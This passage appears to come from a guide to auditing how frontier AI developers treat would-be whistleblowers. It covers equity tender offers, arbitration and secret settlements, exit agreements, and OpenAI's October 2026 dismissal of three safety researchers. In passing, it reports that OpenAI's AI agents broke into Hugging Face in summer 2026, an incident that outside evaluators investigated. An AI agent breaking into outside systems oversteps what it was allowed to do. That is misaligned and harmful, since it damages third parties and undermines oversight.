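In June 2024 OpenAI told employees that current and former staff could participate equally in its annual tender offers. In August Altman said the company had removed the provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity, according to an article on the financial site CapEdge. OpenAI had also told a group of senators that it had updated the relevant exit documents in July. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, asked for copies of those documents and asked which document would govern if the employee handbook conflicted with an employment agreement. An auditor should also ask which document governs equity, because a promise in a letter or a post may not override a signed plan.

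The next tender offer favored current employees over former ones. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, while Goldman puts the amount eligible for sale at $2 billion. Eligible current employees could sell up to $10 million each. Former employees had the same limit, but OpenAI assured them of selling only $2 million each if holders offered more stock than SoftBank would buy. If everyone had tried to sell all their eligible stock, the whole $400 million shortfall would have fallen on former employees. The rules were better than the earlier ones and did not single out critics, but employees who resigned in protest would have lost priority in selling their stock.

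OpenAI has since held two much larger sales. About 75 of the 600 sellers in October 2025 reached the individual limit of $30 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, confirms that former employees took part. In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares with its own money rather than bringing in outside investors, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI therefore both decided who could sell and bought the shares, so there was no outside buyer who might have noticed an odd exclusion.

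| OpenAI tender offer | Amount | Company valuation | Limit per person | Former employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | $10 million | Ranked after current staff, with $2 million assured | Goldman |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | About $500 billion | $30 million | Took part, priority not public | Smalera |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Not public | Took part, priority not public | 金融界 |

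Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. Neither company appears to have published its full eligibility rules, so outsiders can't tell whether current staff still get priority or whether either company could exclude a critic. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta don't depend on tender offers in the same way, because Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded.

### What speaking could cost

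Suppose the engineer who is worried about a pathogen attack has left the invented developer and holds $2 million in vested equity. After reading the equity plan, they think that if they criticise the company publicly, there is a 10% chance it will cancel all their equity, a 30% chance it will leave the equity in place but exclude them from tender offers, and a 60% chance it will do nothing. Exclusion would cost them 40% of the equity's value, because they would have to wait years to sell or sell privately at a discount.

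The expected cost of speaking is:

- Cancellation: 10% × $2,000,000 = $200,000
- Exclusion: 30% × 40% × $2,000,000 = $240,000
- Total: $440,000

The percentages reflect the engineer's fears, and the company may never have cancelled anyone's equity or excluded anyone. Those fears still affect the decision, because the engineer can't see how the company has treated other people. An auditor could replace the percentages with employees' answers to an anonymous survey.

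In this example, exclusion accounts for more than half of the cost. If the company promises only that it will not cancel vested equity, as OpenAI did in May 2024, the expected cost falls to $240,000, which still gives the engineer good reason to stay silent.

The calculation also understates the pressure on someone whose savings are mostly in company equity. Suppose the $2 million is 85% of the engineer's wealth, about the same share as Kokotajlo's stake. Economists often model caution by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, the engineer would give up about $635,000 to avoid a 10% chance of losing the equity.

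### Comparing critics with other holders

The auditor can test whether a company has used its discretion against critics by comparing those critics with other leavers and current staff. The comparison should start with everyone who held eligible equity when the tender offer opened, not just those who sold. People can have good reasons not to sell. 金融界 reports that Anthropic's staff sold less in 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some expected to get more for their shares after a listing.

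For each holder, the auditor records whether the company invited them to sell, the limit it set, the price, and the amounts they offered and sold. The equity administrator's records should contain most of this. OpenAI's 2024 exit letter, for instance, directed departing employees to an account on the equity platform Shareworks. The invitation list may be in the finance department's email.

At the invented developer's latest tender offer, 2,500 people met the written rules:

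| Invented developer's holders | Met the written rules | Received an invitation | Limit per person | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 2,100 | 2,100 | $10 million | $200 |
| Other leavers | 395 | 380 | $2 million | $200 |
| Known critics who have left | 5 | 3 | $2 million | $200 |

The company excluded two of the five critics (40%) and 4% of the other leavers. If it had picked the 17 excluded people at random from all 400 leavers, the chance of excluding two or more critics would have been less than 2%. That is good reason to ask how the company drew up the list, but it doesn't prove retaliation. The two critics might have asked the company not to contact them, or both might have joined a competitor. The second explanation would be weak if the written rules didn't mention joining a competitor and the company had invited others who did so.

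With only five critics, the result depends heavily on one or two people. If the company had left out only one critic and the same 15 other leavers, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about 19% of the time. Inviting all five wouldn't clear the company, because a company that excluded each critic with a probability of 30%, as the engineer fears, would still invite all five about 17% of the time.

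Combining several tender offers adds limited evidence, because a manager's single decision to blacklist someone may make that person miss three sales. The auditor should count each person once, and read the emails and minutes about each exclusion.

The comparison also misses the people whom the threat silenced. Someone who said nothing for fear of exclusion is counted among the other leavers, and probably received an invitation and the full price. A more effective threat therefore leaves fewer critics to compare.

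The auditor should record a lower sale limit for former employees even if it applies equally to critics and non-critics, because it can deter staff from resigning to speak publicly. In the table, former employees can sell up to $2 million in equity, while current staff can sell up to $10 million. A researcher with $6 million in equity who resigns to speak publicly could therefore be unable to sell $4 million of it in this sale.

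Prices are more likely to differ in repurchases and private sales than within a tender offer. The auditor compares each repurchase price with the price in the nearest tender offer, and each refused transfer with similar transfers that the company approved.

### What a stock-market listing changes

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not set a date by August, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. A listing would remove much of a company's control over employees' equity. Holders of freely tradable shares could sell at the market price without an invitation to a tender offer, so a former employee could sell everything before speaking about safety concerns.

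Some controls would remain after a listing, at least for a time. The banks that handle the listing usually have employees agree not to sell for about six months. If the company or the banks can release some holders early, the auditor should check who benefited. Shares issued before the listing may also carry a legend, a note that restricts their sale, and the holder may need the company's help to remove it. A company could delay a critic's sale by taking weeks over the paperwork.

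A stock market listing doesn't by itself change the terms of an equity plan. Unvested shares still depend on continued employment, options can still expire soon after someone leaves, and clauses on dismissal for cause or clawback stay in force unless the company amends them. Current employees may also have to follow a trading policy that limits when they can sell.

Employees may feel the most pressure in the months before a listing. Those who turn down a tender offer in the hope of a higher price later keep more of their wealth in equity that the company still controls. An auditor working in that period should test the existing terms and not assume that the listing will soon make them irrelevant.

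### California's limits on repayment terms

Some contracts discourage people from leaving by making them repay money they have already received. California's AB 692 restricts such terms in workers' contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025) explains that the law voids contracts that require a worker to repay a debt solely because the job has ended. It also voids terms that let the employer start or resume collecting a debt when the job ends, or that impose any "penalty, fee or cost" on a worker whose job ends. The law protects "workers", a wider group than employees.

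An employer can still ask for part of a signing bonus back, provided that:

- the repayment terms are in a separate agreement
- the employer tells the worker to consult a lawyer and allows at least five business days to do so
- the repayment shrinks in proportion to time served, carries no interest and ends within two years of the payment
- the worker could have chosen to receive the bonus at the end of the period, with no duty to repay it
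- the worker chose to leave, or the employer dismissed them for misconduct

Suppose an engineer receives a $240,000 signing bonus with a two-year repayment period and resigns after 15 months because the company has ignored a safety concern. Nine of the 24 months remain, so the company can ask for a prorated $90,000. If the company dismisses the engineer instead, it can recover the money only if the dismissal is for misconduct. The auditor should therefore compare the contract's definition of misconduct with the statute's, and check that the contract's definition excludes protected reports.

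AB 692 does less about clauses that target speech. It probably doesn't cover a duty to repay a bonus "if Employee disparages the Company", because that duty depends on what the person says rather than on the end of the job. It is less clear whether the law covers a contract like OpenAI's former one, under which departing employees lost their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. An employee could argue that the contract imposes a cost because the job has ended. The company could reply that the loss results from refusing to sign. Courts have had less than a year to consider such arguments, so the auditor should describe the law's effect on equity as uncertain.

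A company that breaks the law owes each worker their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If the hypothetical developer had put a banned repayment term in 200 new contracts, it could owe at least $1 million. That is a stronger deterrent than SB 53's $10,000 penalty, but still a small amount for a frontier developer.

### Keeping discretion without the threat

Companies have sensible reasons for many of these powers. The Aestas agreement barred any transfer that would give the company more than 2,000 holders of record or create a duty to register its interests under securities law. It also barred transfers that would make the company a publicly traded partnership for tax purposes. Buyers may want less stock than employees offer, as happened in December 2024, so somebody has to decide how much each employee can sell. A company may also want to keep its shares away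 from competitors, reward people who stay, and cancel the equity of someone who steals model weights.

It can do most of this with rules that apply to everyone. The following wording is an example for the invented developer, and a lawyer should check it before use:

> The Company will offer every holder of vested equity, including former employees, the same price and the same limit in a tender offer. If holders offer more than buyers will take, the Company will reduce every sale by the same percentage. The Company may refuse a transfer only to comply with the law, to stay below a legal limit on the number of holders, or to keep shares from a competitor. It will give its reason in writing within ten days. The Company will not cancel vested equity unless a court or arbitrator finds that the holder committed fraud or theft against the Company. If it repurchases vested equity, it will pay at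 least the price in the latest tender offer. The Company will not use any power over equity because of a report, criticism or refusal to sign an agreement.

Reducing everyone's sale by the same percentage deals with a shortage of buyers without ranking people. If holders offer $2 billion of shares and buyers want $1.6 billion, everyone sells 80% of what they offered. Under OpenAI's December 2024 rules, a former employee who offered $10 million could have sold as little as $2 million. A company can reward current staff with new grants, which don't reduce what anyone has already earned.

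The rule on competitors applies to buyers of the shares, so it doesn't penalize a researcher for joining another laboratory. Requiring the company to give written reasons creates a record for the next auditor. It also makes the final sentence easier to enforce, because an employee can rarely prove the company's motive if the company never had to state one.

A company might object that without a cancellation clause, it could no longer take back equity from someone who leaks valuable secrets. It could still sue for damages, but would first have to prove the breach and the loss. With the clause, the company can cancel the equity first, and the former employee has to pay for a lawsuit or arbitration to get it back.

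## Finding what arbitration and settlements conceal

An engineer who loses their job or equity for reporting a danger can bring a retaliation claim, but outsiders may never hear of it, because the claim can go to a private arbitrator and end in a settlement that both sides promise to keep secret. An auditor who wants to know how many such claims a company has faced has to look for evidence in the company's spending, its insurance and little-known public records.

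### How a claim disappears

OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* binds people from the moment they submit a job application. It covers almost every employment dispute and explicitly lists "whistleblowing" and retaliation. The *Applicant Arbitration Agreement* of Glean, which makes AI tools for businesses, works in much the same way. Such clauses are common in the United States. Bloomberg Law reported around 2018 that they covered some 60 million workers.

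Suppose an engineer who accepted OpenAI's terms reports a dangerous model in March and is out of a job in April. The claim would go through these steps:

1. The engineer sends the company a written demand that sets out the claim and the facts. It goes to the head office and an email address, so there is no public filing.
2. A 30-day cooling-off period begins, in which either side can insist on an informal meeting. If they settle here, no arbitrator ever learns of the claim.
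3. Otherwise the two sides try to agree on an arbitrator. JAMS, a company that runs arbitrations, takes on the case only if they can't.
4. The arbitrator decides the case and gives written reasons to the parties, unless they settle first.
5. In a settlement, the engineer typically gives up the claim for money and promises not to reveal the facts, the amount and sometimes the settlement's existence.

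Settlement, the last step, probably conceals the most. OpenAI's agreement lets people report to government agencies and disclose claims of retaliation, so an engineer could apparently talk about the case while it was going on, but a settlement can take that freedom away.

Even an engineer who wins in arbitration does little to help colleagues. The award isn't binding in anyone else's case, and the agreement stops employees from bringing their claims together, so five engineers with the same complaint would need five arbitrations.

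### Which claims the law keeps in the open

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report corporate fraud, and an employer can't use a clause signed in advance to force their retaliation claims into arbitration. However, Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) describes the act as covering employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. Gitau and colleagues add that Congress extended it to subsidiaries in 2010 and that the Supreme Court later applied it to a public company's contractors. An American employee of Google DeepMind might therefore have a claim under the act, while most staff at a private developer would not.

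Under a 2022 federal law, people who allege sexual harassment or assault can also choose to go to court. Section 1001 of California's Code of Civil Procedure bans settlement terms that hide the facts of a harassment or discrimination claim, though the parties can keep the amount secret. The ban applies once someone has filed the claim in court or with an agency, so it may not cover a claim that the parties settle after a private demand.

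Most retaliation over AI safety falls outside all of these rules. Section 1107.1 of SB 53, reproduced by FindLaw, does not ban arbitration clauses. It lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order, and OpenAI's agreement allows some such requests, so a few cases might appear in court records. A settlement could then hide the rest, although it could not lawfully stop the engineer from contacting the SEC.

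California might have failed if it had used SB 53 to ban arbitration clauses. An earlier state law, AB 51, would have stopped employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Decision Clears the Way for California Employers to Require Arbitration* explains that a federal appeals court kept AB 51 blocked because its challengers were likely to win. They relied on the Federal Arbitration Act, which generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration.

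State courts can still reject an unfair arbitration agreement. In *California Court Rejects Overbroad Employment Arbitration Pact*, Zheliabovskii (2026) reports one such decision and advises employers to limit their agreements to employment disputes and bind both sides equally. OpenAI's agreement covers only employment disputes and binds the company too, so it would probably survive that objection.

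Congress can make exceptions to the Federal Arbitration Act. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the federal whistleblower proposals, none of which has become law, would bar arbitration clauses that employees sign before a dispute. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, reads the Grassley bill as letting workers go to the Labor Department or a court whatever they had signed. It is less clear whether the House draft would bar these clauses. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* doesn't mention arbitration, and Sayidali and colleagues praise the draft only "to an extent". Law360's *Dem Bill Would End Forced Arbitration In Workplace Disputes* covers a broader bill, reintroduced in July 2026, which would end mandatory arbitration in all employment contracts. Such bans would put more claims on the public record, but the parties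 could probably still settle in secret afterwards.

### Asking for a register and checking it

The auditor asks the company for a register of every employment claim, demand and settlement in the period under review, because a dispute that began with a safety report may appear in the files as a claim for an unpaid bonus. The request should count a lawyer's letter as a claim, and cover former employees and agency workers.

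For each claim, the register records a code for the person, the company that employed them, and the dates on which they raised any concern, left the job and made the claim. It also records the outcome, the payment and what the person promised to keep secret. None of this requires the company to reveal legal advice.

The auditor then looks for the same claims in records that other people keep.

| Source | Trace of a claim | Claims it misses |
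|---|---|---|
| Outside law firms' invoices | A new employment matter soon after someone leaves | Those that the company's own lawyers handled |
| Notices to the insurer | The date and nature of the claim | Those outside the policy |
| Payroll and equity records | Severance above the usual formula, faster vesting or a longer deadline to exercise options | Those that someone else paid for, or that ended without payment |
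| Arbitration providers' published data | The company's name, the dates and the outcome | Those that settled early or went to a privately chosen arbitrator |
| Court dockets | A request to send a lawsuit to arbitration or to confirm an award | Those that never reached a court |

Insurance notices are especially useful because a company may lose its cover if it tells its insurer about a claim too late, so it has a reason to report even claims it would rather keep private. If the company has a dedicated address for arbitration demands, as OpenAI does, the auditor can also compare the messages received there with the register.

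An auditor can compare severance payments with the developer's usual formula. Suppose the invented developer normally pays two weeks' salary for each year of service. An engineer who earned $260,000 a year, or $5,000 a week, and stayed four years would get $40,000. If payroll shows $300,000, the auditor asks what the other $260,000 was for. The explanation may be ordinary, such as a term in an executive's original contract.

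Court dockets sometimes show how an arbitration began and ended. Tesla's *Petition to Confirm Arbitration Award* (2021) states that a former employee sued the company for defamation in January 2019. Tesla asked the court that April to send the case to arbitration under her employment agreement, and in December 2021 it petitioned to confirm the award. If she had gone straight to arbitration and settled, there might have been no court record.

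### What arbitration providers must publish

California requires private arbitration companies to publish data on consumer cases, a category in which the state includes employment disputes. The current list of fields comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 707* (2019), which amended section 1281.96 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Providers must update the data at least quarterly and cover the preceding five years. For each case they publish:

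- the employer's name, and how often it has used the provider before for arbitration or mediation
- the type of dispute and, for employment cases, the employee's salary band
- the dates of the demand, the arbitrator's appointment and the outcome
- how the case ended, who won, the amount claimed and any award
- the arbitrator's name and fee, and the name of the employee's lawyer

The list omits the employee's name and the legal basis of the claim, so an entry won't show whether an employment dispute was about retaliation or overtime.

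Judicate West's *Consumer Arbitration Disclosures* (2024), for example, lists an employment claim filed in March 2024 against a restaurant company and a named individual. The entry identifies the employee only as "Claimant" and gives a salary of at least $250,000. The respondents were to pay all $8,790 in fees, and each had two previous cases with Judicate West.

The count of previous cases can reveal missing ones. If a developer's latest entry shows three previous arbitrations and the auditor has found only two, the third may be older than five years or unrelated to employment. The mediation count is perhaps more valuable, because a claim that settles in mediation gets no entry of its own but raises the count in the company's next arbitration entry.

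The auditor should search for every legal entity in the group, since the employer in OpenAI's agreement is OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Saving each quarterly file also helps, because older cases drop out of the data. JAMS's *Consumer Case Information* and the report described in the American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Dispute Resolution* both cover cases that ended in the last five years, so pending cases do not yet appear. CPR, a smaller provider, also publishes a searchable spreadsheet.

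A search that finds no arbitration cases is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI and Glean both let the parties choose their own arbitrator first, and if they do, there may be no arbitration provider to publish a record of the case.

### Two claims on the register, five elsewhere

The invented developer's legal department supplies a register with two claims from the last five years. Finance lists nine severance payments above the formula, six of which have documented explanations that don't involve a dispute. Setting those six aside leaves the auditor with 12 traces of claims from four sources. The auditor matches them by date and personal code and finds that they belong to five people.

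| Invented developer's claims | Register | Law firm invoices | Insurer | Payment above formula | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: company won before an arbitrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: settled with a privately chosen arbitrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: settled after a lawyer's letter | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D: settled during the cooling-off period | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
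| E: agency worker's claim, settled | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The auditor had already read the settlements of claims C and D among the 12 individually negotiated agreements at the outside law firm. They did not mention a dispute, so they looked like ordinary separation agreements. Claim E appears only in a provider's data, which names both the staffing agency and the developer. The agency's insurer paid the settlement.

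The legal department says it listed only cases against the developer that had reached an arbitrator, and that it considered E the agency's problem. The explanation is believable, and it shows why the request has to define "claim". The auditor has the department correct the register, then checks whether the board had seen the old one. Directors who relied on the old register would have known of 40% of the claims.

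The register omitted three of the five claims, including C and E, the two from people who had raised safety concerns. Omitting three claims at random would leave out both safety claims 30% of the time, so the pattern may be due to chance. The auditor can report the omission without alleging a motive.

Five is also a minimum, because a claim that the company's own lawyers settled for a good reference and no money would not appear in any of these sources. A settlement also does not prove retaliation. A company that expects to spend $300,000 defending a weak claim may sensibly pay $100,000 to end it. For C and E, the auditor needs to read what the company wrote about each person before and after they raised the concern.

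### Why some claimants prefer privacy

Arbitration can be faster than a lawsuit. According to AAA, the median consumer case that ended in an award in 2025 took just over nine months, compared with just over 34 months to reach trial in federal court. But AAA sells arbitration, and a dispute over a faulty product is usually simpler than one over why a company dismissed someone, so employees may not save as much time. Even nine months is too long for an engineer whose stock options expire 60 days after leaving.

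Arbitration can also be cheaper for the employee, because OpenAI pays the costs except for a filing fee no higher than a court's. But unless the arbitrator allows more, each side can question only three witnesses of fact under oath and put only ten written questions to the other. These limits probably hurt the employee more, since most of the people who know the reasons for the dismissal work for the company.

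The published data can help show how employees fare against a particular company, but the recorded winner can be misleading. Under the California definition, the prevailing party can be whoever recovers any money overall, so an engineer who claims $2 million and receives $5,000 could count as the winner. The auditor should compare the award with the claim, and remember that settled cases, which may include the strongest ones, show no award.

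Some claimants want a secret settlement. A company may pay more for silence, and because AI safety is a small field, a researcher may not want the next employer to find a lawsuit with their name on it. California's law on harassment settlements allows for this concern by letting the claimant, but not the employer, ask to keep the claimant's identity secret.

The cost falls on people outside the deal. If a manager has punished three people for raising concerns and the company has settled with each in secret, a fourth employee has no warning. That is a good reason to give the choice to the claimant instead of banning private settlements altogether. The invented developer could use wording like this, subject to a lawyer's review:

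> If you believe the Company punished you for raising a safety concern, you may choose court or arbitration after the dispute arises. A settlement may keep the amount secret. It will keep the facts secret only if you ask, and it will never stop you from reporting a danger to a government body.

An auditor who finds a mandatory arbitration clause should record it as a deterrent to safety claims, even if it is lawful. The finding is more serious if the company's standard settlement also hides the facts.

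### Reporting the numbers without naming anyone

The public version of the audit can state that the invented developer faced at least five employment claims in five years and that its register listed two. It should not break the five claims down by team, year or type of concern, because former colleagues might then work out who made them.

If the report gives the total number of claims and the number unrelated to safety, readers can also subtract to find the number that were related. They can compare reports too. If the total rises by one in a year when a single well-known researcher left, readers could guess whose claim it was. To prevent this, the auditor can publish "fewer than five" for any small group, leave out figures that would let readers work out the exact number, and give the full breakdown to the board.

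The auditor should also avoid linking a finding to an entry in an arbitration provider's data. A remark that one safety claim ended in arbitration last June might lead readers to an entry that lists the lawyer's name and the amount claimed, which the claimant may have agreed to keep secret.

Some settlements forbid the company from disclosing that they exist. The company should check whether such an agreement allows disclosure to auditors, as many do for financial audits. If it doesn't, the company can give the auditor its standard settlement wording and the number of such settlements, or ask for consent from the person who signed it through their lawyer. The auditor should not contact that person directly about the settlement, because answering could breach it.

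## Comparing the contracts with what happens when people leave

A separation agreement may give an engineer 21 days to sign, while the company's cover email sets a deadline of Friday. An auditor who read only the agreement would record a reasonable deadline. A company can also be more lenient than its documents, for example by extending a seven-day deadline for anyone who asks. The auditor therefore records both what the documents require and how the company treated the people who left.

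### From notice to final payment

An engineer who resigns from the fictional developer first tells their manager. Human resources then holds an exit meeting and emails the engineer a separation agreement. The engineer signs it, objects to it or refuses to sign. They return their laptop on the last day and receive their final pay.

| Stage | Where pressure can enter | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The engineer can't see the separation agreement until they have resigned | Find the date on which each leaver first received the full text |
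| Exit meeting | Human resources warns that vested shares "could be affected", although the equity plan contains no such rule | Interview leavers; read the script and training notes for these meetings |
| Covering email | It sets an earlier date than the agreement, or calls unusual terms standard | Read the complete email thread |
| Signing period | The electronic link expires before the agreement's own deadline | Compare the e-signature log with the text |
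| Request for a lawyer | The company refuses more time, or doesn't reply until the deadline has passed | Search for every such request and read the reply |
| Objection | Only people who object get better terms | Compare their final agreements with everyone else's |
| Last day | The engineer loses access to the system that holds their own contracts | Go through the process as a leaver |
| Final payment | The company holds back money it already owes until the engineer signs | Compare payment dates with signing dates |

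Some of this pressure is unlawful in California. An employer can't make someone sign a release to get wages it already owes them. It must also tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, and give them at least five business days to do so. An employee may sign sooner, but the employer can't pressure them to by threatening to withdraw the offer or by offering better terms for signing early. A deadline of seven calendar days normally includes five business days, but only four if a public holiday falls on a weekday.

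### Email threads and signing times

The auditor should take the email threads from the company's mail server, because a personnel file may contain only the last message. It makes sense to start with the 217 leavers whose files the auditor already plans to read or trace. If a thread ends with "Can we discuss this by phone?", the auditor has to ask the leaver what happened on the call.

Signing times can show whether a deadline affected people's decisions. The hypothetical developer sent 731 separation agreements through its e-signature systems. In 200 of these, the agreement allowed 21 days to sign, but the link expired after seven. All 30 people in this group who asked for more time got it, so the company can truthfully tell the auditor that it has never refused an extension.

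The other 170 never asked, and 68 of them (40%) signed on the seventh day. Among people whose link stayed open for 21 days, only 5% signed on the seventh day. The difference strongly suggests that many of the 68 were responding to the expiry date. With more time they might have consulted a lawyer, though the difference doesn't show that they would have refused to sign.

The auditor also checks whether people who objected got better terms. Nine of the developer's 19 one-off separation agreements have a narrower duty of confidentiality than the template, and in all nine cases a lawyer had written to the developer on the employee's behalf. The 654 people who signed a template version got the broader duty. The developer may have had a good reason to treat the nine differently, perhaps because they knew fewer secrets. If it didn't, it was willing to do without the broader wording but offered the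 narrower version only to people who could pay for a lawyer.

### Interviews with leavers

Emails don't record what someone said in an exit meeting, so the auditor has to interview people who attended one. The auditor chooses them from the payroll list, because the company would tend to suggest people who left on good terms.

Before the first interview, the company should confirm in writing that no agreement or policy prevents people who leave from speaking to the auditor, and that it will not penalise anyone for doing so. Otherwise, a person who promised to keep their exit terms secret could breach that promise by answering. The outside firm that holds the key linking codes to names can send the invitations, and replies can go straight to the auditor, so the company never learns who took part. However, the auditor approaches people with confidential settlements only through their lawyers.

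The interviewer should start with an open question, such as "What did you think would happen if you didn't sign?", before showing the former employee any documents. Asking "Did they threaten your equity?" encourages the person to say yes. Recent leavers are better witnesses because memories of a meeting three years ago are unreliable. If two people who have never met remember the same human resources employee using the same phrase about their shares, their accounts together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

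People who are still afraid of the company are probably less likely to agree to an interview. Suppose the auditor invites 60 randomly chosen leavers, 40 agree, and 10 of those say they were warned that they could lose vested equity. That is 25% of those interviewed, but the share among all 60 could be as low as 17%, if none of the other 20 were warned, or as high as 50%, if all of them were. The auditor should report the whole range.

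The auditor should invite all 70 people who refused to sign, whether or not the random selection includes them. They made no exit promises, although their earlier confidentiality agreements still bind them, and they know how the company reacts to a refusal. The auditor asks whether the company made them a second offer, whether anyone contacted them again about their equity and whether the company later left them out of a share sale. These people are not typical of employees who leave, and they may have been wealthier or angrier than those who signed. Their accounts therefore show how the company treats people who refuse, but not how often people feel pressure to sign.

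### Going through an exit as a leaver

The auditor can also play a departing employee, from resignation to final payslip. The company creates a test employee for this, with a salary, some vested options and a leaving date. The auditor asks to see the separation agreement before resigning and requests two more weeks to consult a lawyer. They also ask what will happen to the options if they don't sign, and whether they may still report a safety concern to the California Attorney General. They write down each answer word for word.

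Human resources staff will probably be more careful than usual if they know about the test, so a director or the head of internal audit can approve an unannounced one, on the condition that nobody disciplines the staff member who handles it. A wrong answer often comes from a bad script, and punishing one person for it would make colleagues less candid with the next auditor.

The test works best for ordinary resignations. Lawyers or executives may handle a well-known critic's exit, which the test can't reproduce with an invented employee. For those cases, the auditor can ask departing employees for permission to sit in on their meetings, or rely on threads and interviews.

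A dismissed employee may have no notice period and no separation agreement to negotiate. In that case, the auditor examines the stated reason for the dismissal, which is often a breach of policy.

### When a policy does the work of a clause

An information-handling policy sets out which information is sensitive, who may receive it, and which devices and apps staff may use. A company can change the policy immediately without anyone's signature, and can usually dismiss someone for a breach without proving to a court that the disclosure did harm. If an equity plan treats a material breach of policy as cause for dismissal, as SpaceX's does, the employee may also lose their options.

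AI developers need policies on how staff communicate about their work, because a careless message can reveal a model's design. These policies deter safety reports when they are so broad or vague that most people break them at some point. If a developer bans all work conversations on personal phones but half the staff text outside evaluators to arrange meetings, managers can choose whom to punish. An engineer might reasonably fear that raising a concern will prompt someone to look for a breach.

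The auditor therefore applies the six disclosures to the policy's text, as with a contract. The auditor also obtains the record of every breach the company has investigated, including those that ended with a warning or no action, and checks who received which penalty.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

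OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). On 9 October it added that the policies were "clear" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Huo reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

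The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

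The three set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow their reasoning. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

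Wang's case is different because OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which was unrelated to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues write that she had received access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. An auditor should investigate the three dismissals separately, since OpenAI could be right about one and wrong about another.

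On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal published an investigation that gave more details. According to Free Press Journal's summary, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. In September, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had set messages to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said using it was not the only reason for the firings.

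These details make OpenAI's account more believable, because they describe specific conduct and an investigation that came before the dismissals. They don't show that anyone shared a model design. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but they may also have destroyed evidence that would clear an innocent person.

The researchers probably had little legal protection for what they told outsiders. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers. The law might help them more if OpenAI really fired them for something they had said inside the company, because SB 53 protects some internal reports of catastrophic danger.

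### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

| Evidence | Would favour OpenAI's account | Would favour the researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier enforcement | OpenAI dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar conduct | Other staff did the same and kept their jobs |
| Clarity of the policy | A dated rule forbade the conduct before it happened | The rule came later, or a manager had approved the conduct |
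| Timing | The investigation began with everyone who could have leaked the information | It began with these three, after they had raised concerns |

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The case suggests that the company already treated some sharing with outsiders as grounds for dismissal, which modestly supports its account. But Aschenbrenner worked on safety and Izmailov had spent time on the safety team, so their dismissals don't show whether OpenAI is equally strict with employees who haven't worked on safety.

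An auditor with access to the records could make that comparison, but only between employees who did similar things. Suppose that 200 people at the invented developer messaged outsiders on an unapproved app last year. Twenty of them worked on safety, and the company dismissed three people, all from that group. The chance of that result would be less than one in 1,000 if the company had picked three of the 200 at random. But perhaps only 12 people sent technical material, five of whom worked on safety. Picking three of those 12 at random would produce the same result about 4.5% of the time. That result would still need explaining, but it is much weaker evidence of retaliation.

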